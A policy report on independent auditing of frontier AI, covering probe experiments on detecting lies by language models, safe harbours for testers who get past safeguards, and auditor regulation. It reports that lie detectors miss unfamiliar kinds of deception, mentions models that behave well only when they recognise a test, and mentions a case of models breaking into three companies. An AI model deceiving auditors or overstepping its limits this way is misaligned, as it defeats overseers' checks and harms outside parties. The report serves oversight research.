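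The first task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups. Each estimate used a probe of 4 to 100 queries. For reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the inner layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. If the true gap between the groups is 10 percentage points, an error of 0.10 is as large as the gap. Access added little because the gap is the difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, and the auditor can already see those outputs.

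In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the underlying score and then all the inner layers raised the average to roughly 0.69.

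The third task was to detect lies by four open language models. The results below are averages.

| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no inner layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one inner layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one inner layer | 0.98 |

In this audit, having thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for not seeing inside the model, though the best results needed both. Most of the benefit of seeing inside came from the single layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company could therefore show an auditor that one layer and keep the rest private without weakening this particular audit much.

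That arrangement wouldn't suit every model. On Mistral's model, deeper layers continued to help, and extra transcripts could make up for missing access. In the second task, extra queries could not replace access.

More worryingly, the probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With maximum data and access, their average AUROC was 0.99 for the familiar kind but 0.67 for new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model gives a different answer from the one it would give under neutral conditions, the probes did no better than guessing for two of the models. More data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, and more access sometimes did too, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they trained on.

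An auditor with complete access and a detector that scores 0.99 could therefore still miss most of the deception that matters if the model deceives people in an unfamiliar way. A developer that advertised the 0.99 score would be reporting an accurate figure, but one that doesn't measure how well the detector catches unfamiliar kinds of deception.

Unlike in these simulations, nobody can give a real auditor a complete list of a frontier model's lies to learn from. The investigators at OpenAI read company documents, interviewed staff and changed their questions in response to what they found, none of which the probes could do. A better method might also get more out of the same resources. The experiments are therefore better evidence that different audits need different resources than they are for any particular estimate of how much of one resource can replace another.

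### Access without agreed evidence

An evaluator with excellent access may still not know how to judge what it sees. Cotra (2026), one of the three Hugging Face investigators, makes this argument in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

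Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, in remarks that EconoTimes attributes to TechCrunch. If a second team cannot repeat a test, the public has to rely on the first team's judgement, however much access that team had.

More access can let an outside evaluator establish what a model did or what a company knew, but it cannot make a vague threshold precise. When METR reviewed automated research at Anthropic, it had extensive non-public data but could only call it "plausible" that the models had crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic itself had found its thresholds ambiguous.

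Embedded evaluators can still be useful before the science improves. They can check whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model, whether the company followed its own safety framework, and whether its public account of an incident matches its records. These are largely questions of fact. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is not, and working inside the company doesn't give evaluators the authority to decide it.

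### Testing without an invitation

Many researchers have no agreement with a developer and test its public products as ordinary users. They may break the developer's terms of use by trying to get past a model's safeguards, even if they plan to report what they find. The developer could close their accounts or threaten legal action, which gives cautious researchers a reason to avoid the most useful tests.

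Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", rules or promises that protect good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would cover only researchers and auditors who follow established best practices. It would also be limited so that people who cause harm could not escape liability by calling themselves researchers.

That condition is sensible, but AI research has few established practices for it to refer to. If a safe harbour required only "responsible" testing, researchers could find out only afterwards whether it covered them. Developers could begin by borrowing narrower rules from software security that researchers could check before starting, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it and staying out of other users' data.

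Independent testers have much less access than embedded evaluators but more freedom to publish. Someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can report it without the developer's approval. But they usually cannot tell how often users get past the safeguards in the same way, because the developer holds the usage records.

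## Should criteria be fixed now or left open?

A regulator that wants to license auditors, protect good-faith testers or require an evaluation has to refer to criteria that mostly don't exist yet. It could wait for better science, write rules now and revise them later, or license private firms to develop the tests. Some critics worry more about who writes the rules than about when they are written, because a weak certificate can make a careless company look safe.

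### Waiting for the science

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (January 2024) argued that tests of AI models were not reliable enough to support decisions as serious as blocking a release. It cites research in which subtle changes to the format of a prompt moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had found that changing "(A)" to "(1)" in a list of answers could shift a score by about 5 points. A company blocked from launching a product because of such a score would have good grounds to challenge the decision in court.

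Apollo used aviation to show how a field matures. In the early 1900s, pioneers mostly tried to get aircraft to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, the industry and governments began to agree on basic standards, and after about 1960 regulators enforced detailed rules backed by statistics. Apollo calls a field "ready for law" once people widely agree on the tests and on what follows from each result. Two years after Apollo's work, Ziosi and colleagues found a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus", so frontier AI still falls short of that.

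The aviation example doesn't really support waiting, though. The US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which Apollo Research places in the middle period, had the government license pilots and certify aircraft decades before regulators set numerical limits on catastrophic failures. Apollo did not oppose early standards either. It wrote in comments to NIST that "clear guidance and standards" could help small businesses compete and make investments less risky.

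A better reason for caution is that a weak early measure may be hard to remove. In 2023, a Biden administration executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, before any model on the market had crossed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and Illinois have since used the same number. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, finds "no strong technical basis" for it and cites an Epoch AI projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030. A benchmark written into law could age even faster. A law that named SWE-bench Verified when it came out in August 2024 would have been relying on an outdated test within 18 months.

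Formal standards are also slow to write. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as their case study. They report that an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months and about 500-fold in 36. Wider participation can slow the process further, because newcomers reopen questions that a committee had nearly settled. ISO has faster procedures, but these involve less scrutiny and make it easier for companies to get their own way.

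Roberts and Ziosi want to divide the work rather than have everyone wait. Bodies such as ISO would write standards for management processes and well-understood problems, while faster groups, such as MLCommons and the government AI institutes, would write the detailed test specifications. For example, a standard could require a developer to test for bias and record how it did so, while a separate document specified the current test. The test could then change without anyone revising the standard.

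### Rules about process now

One argument for setting minimum rules now is that companies go on judging their own models while everyone waits. Anthropic has moved towards this view. In 2024 it expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but wrote that "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". By June 2026 its chief executive wanted mandatory outside testing for four risks and a ban on selling models that failed to meet high safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on AI auditing, quotes both statements.

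Anthropic also proposed that developers start working with an independent evaluator within six months of such a law. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, question the company, and publish a review. None of this depends on a particular benchmark, so a legislature could require it before scientists agree on how to measure the risks.

American accounting developed in much this way. After the crash of 1929, federal law began to require companies that sold securities to the public to have their accounts independently audited, but auditors had few detailed rules to apply. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug wholesaler, had invented about $19 million of inventory and customer debts. Its auditors had not inspected the inventory or confirmed the debts with customers, because it was not customary to do so. The profession made both checks standard the next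 year. The independent board that now writes American accounting rules was not created until 1973.

Auditors largely supervised one another until Enron and WorldCom, both clients of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2001 and 2002. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It registers the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work, and can fine or bar those that break the rules. It inspects the firms with the most listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the auditors it inspects.

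Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors, with standards subject to the government's final approval, to keep audits from turning into a "checkbox exercise". The PCAOB's results suggest that such a body would find many deficient audits. In 46 per cent of the audits reviewed in its 2023 inspections, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, which raises the figure, but accountants have had far longer than AI evaluators to develop their methods.

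The history of accounting supports starting with process rules, but AI differs in two ways. Accountants improved their rules after investors had lost money, while a comparable failure in AI might kill people. Good procedures also last longer in financial auditing. Auditors have inspected stock since 1939, whereas instructions for drawing out a model's full ability may be obsolete within a year. Rules about access, record-keeping and disclosure should last longer than rules about technique, so they are safer to fix first.

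### Licensing competing verifiers

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and its successor, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. These regulators would write the technical requirements and compete to sell their services to AI companies. A regulator that failed to deliver the outcomes would lose its licence, which is meant to keep regulators from competing by being lenient.

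California has adopted a voluntary scheme with some of these features. CIO Dive reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on private verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's sponsor, the law takes effect on 1 January and requires verifiers to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess.

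Fathom's *Independent oversight marketplace for AI* describes a verifier's certificate as a "gold standard" seal of approval. Fathom campaigned for SB 813. In ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, says that this approach "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law". That answers the worry about outdated tests well, but somebody still has to judge whether a verifier's tests are good.

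Credit rating agencies are an uncomfortable precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US government officially recognised several private agencies, and financial regulations relied on their ratings. The banks that put together mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere, so competition encouraged leniency. Moody's later cut 73 per cent of its 2006 triple-A ratings on mortgage securities to junk, according to the official inquiry into the crisis, but the agencies kept their official status.

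*Regulatory Markets* anticipates part of this problem. It says the government needs enough expertise to evaluate what the private regulators achieve, and that those regulators must face a realistic threat of losing their licences. *Both eyes open* (2023) models the incentives in such a market and asks whether new private regulators could survive or whether AI companies would buy them out.

Expertise is a problem even in mature industries. Freedman and Hadfield support their case by noting that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. But the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

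The threat of losing a licence is also weak against catastrophic risks, because even a careless verifier may go years without a disaster. Suppose the government accepts a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 1,000 for each model, but a careless verifier approves models with a chance of 1 in 100. If five of its models are in use at any time, the verifier still has a 78 per cent chance of a clean record after five years. A careful verifier whose models meet the government's limit has a 98 per cent chance, so the government would struggle to tell the two apart by results alone.

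It would therefore have to inspect the verifiers' methods, using criteria that the market was supposed to supply. It could get direct evidence by giving each verifier a model with a planted flaw and checking whether the verifier finds it. This would at least catch the worst verifiers, though a firm that finds planted flaws may still miss natural ones.

### Certificates as cover

Audit-washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", means using an audit or certificate to make a company look more trustworthy than the work behind it justifies. Critics made a similar complaint about pymetrics's audit of its hiring software, and some now worry about a regulator designed by the companies it would regulate.

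In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Leading AI companies would pay for it, and its board would include independent experts. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Testing could become mandatory once it proved effective. OpenAI said in September that the largest AI companies were working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

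Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites reports that the proposed authority would set standards for testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors. It could start work by early 2027 without government oversight, and its enforcement powers are undecided. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled inside the Trump administration.

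FINRA's record partly supports the critics. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, thought at least 13 firms qualified. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said that its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Yet FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, while under current plans the AI body would have no equivalent overseer.

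Companies can influence formal standards too. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that Big Tech pays people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Large companies can also place experts on several national committees, each of which has a vote at ISO. But some of the most important AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards work, so a formal standard could reflect the interests of big technology companies without drawing on the knowledge of the people who build frontier models.

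A scandal over breast implants shows how certification can fail even when the rules are sound. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. The certifier did not test the implants or examine the purchasing records that could have exposed the fraud. French inspectors uncovered it in 2010, after about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

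PIP was already breaking the rules, so a stricter limit on silicone would not have helped these women. Surprise visits and a few laboratory tests might have, and the European Union has since required unannounced audits of companies that make such devices. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar weakness because it doesn't cover a developer's models. An AI auditor could do the equivalent of a surprise visit by choosing which transcripts to read. OpenAI at first made that choice for the Hugging Face investigators.

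Audit-washing is therefore more a reason to strengthen audits than to delay them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he understood the pragmatism of Hassabis's plan but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, along with independent audits. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. Even the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind want outside scrutiny before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Much of the remaining argument is about who would control the outside reviewers.

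### Where the disagreement could be tested

The case for waiting depends heavily on how fast a rule-maker can correct a mistake. The useful evidence is how long it takes to fix a fault once it is discovered. OpenAI took five months to retract its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, an easy change because no law was involved. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is still in use after three years. A June draft of California's SB 813 would have required a state commission to review its standards at least once a year, which is faster than ISO but slow compared with the release of new models. Companies revise their own frameworks faster than any of these bodies, but in doing so they change the rules by which outsiders judge them.

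Supporters of early rules also assume that process rules reduce harm even when nobody can measure the risk well. Research on workplace safety gives this assumption some support. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson found that Californian workplaces the state had inspected at random had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than similar workplaces it had not inspected. This result may not carry over to AI, because workplace injuries are common enough to count and inspectors can recognise hazards such as unguarded machines.

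Some AI failures resemble the unguarded machine, such as the contractor's mistake that let Anthropic's models break into three companies. A rule requiring developers to check whether test environments are connected to the internet, and to review their logs promptly, could have caught the mistake without new science. The same rule would help much less with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

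An Illinois law could provide some evidence. In July, DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only American AI law requiring third-party audits, although New York City already required them for hiring tools. Researchers could compare how many incidents frontier developers discover before and after the audits begin. They would have to interpret the numbers carefully, because a good audit should increase the number of known incidents at first, even if it makes the models safer.

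The sides also disagree about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. If a rule is too strict, the developer loses sales and its customers wait longer for a useful model. If it is too lax, much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk, as Hugging Face found. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center making this point about unsafe decisions by developers "whose costs are borne by the American people". Pascal wants strong legal liability as well as regulation.

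Courts may soon provide evidence on this. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If developers have to pay for the harm their models do, they will have more reason to hire a strict verifier. The verifier's own liability matters too. In 2021, more than a decade after the PIP implant fraud came to light, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over the implants. No comparable ruling establishes what an AI verifier would owe the victims of a model it had wrongly approved.
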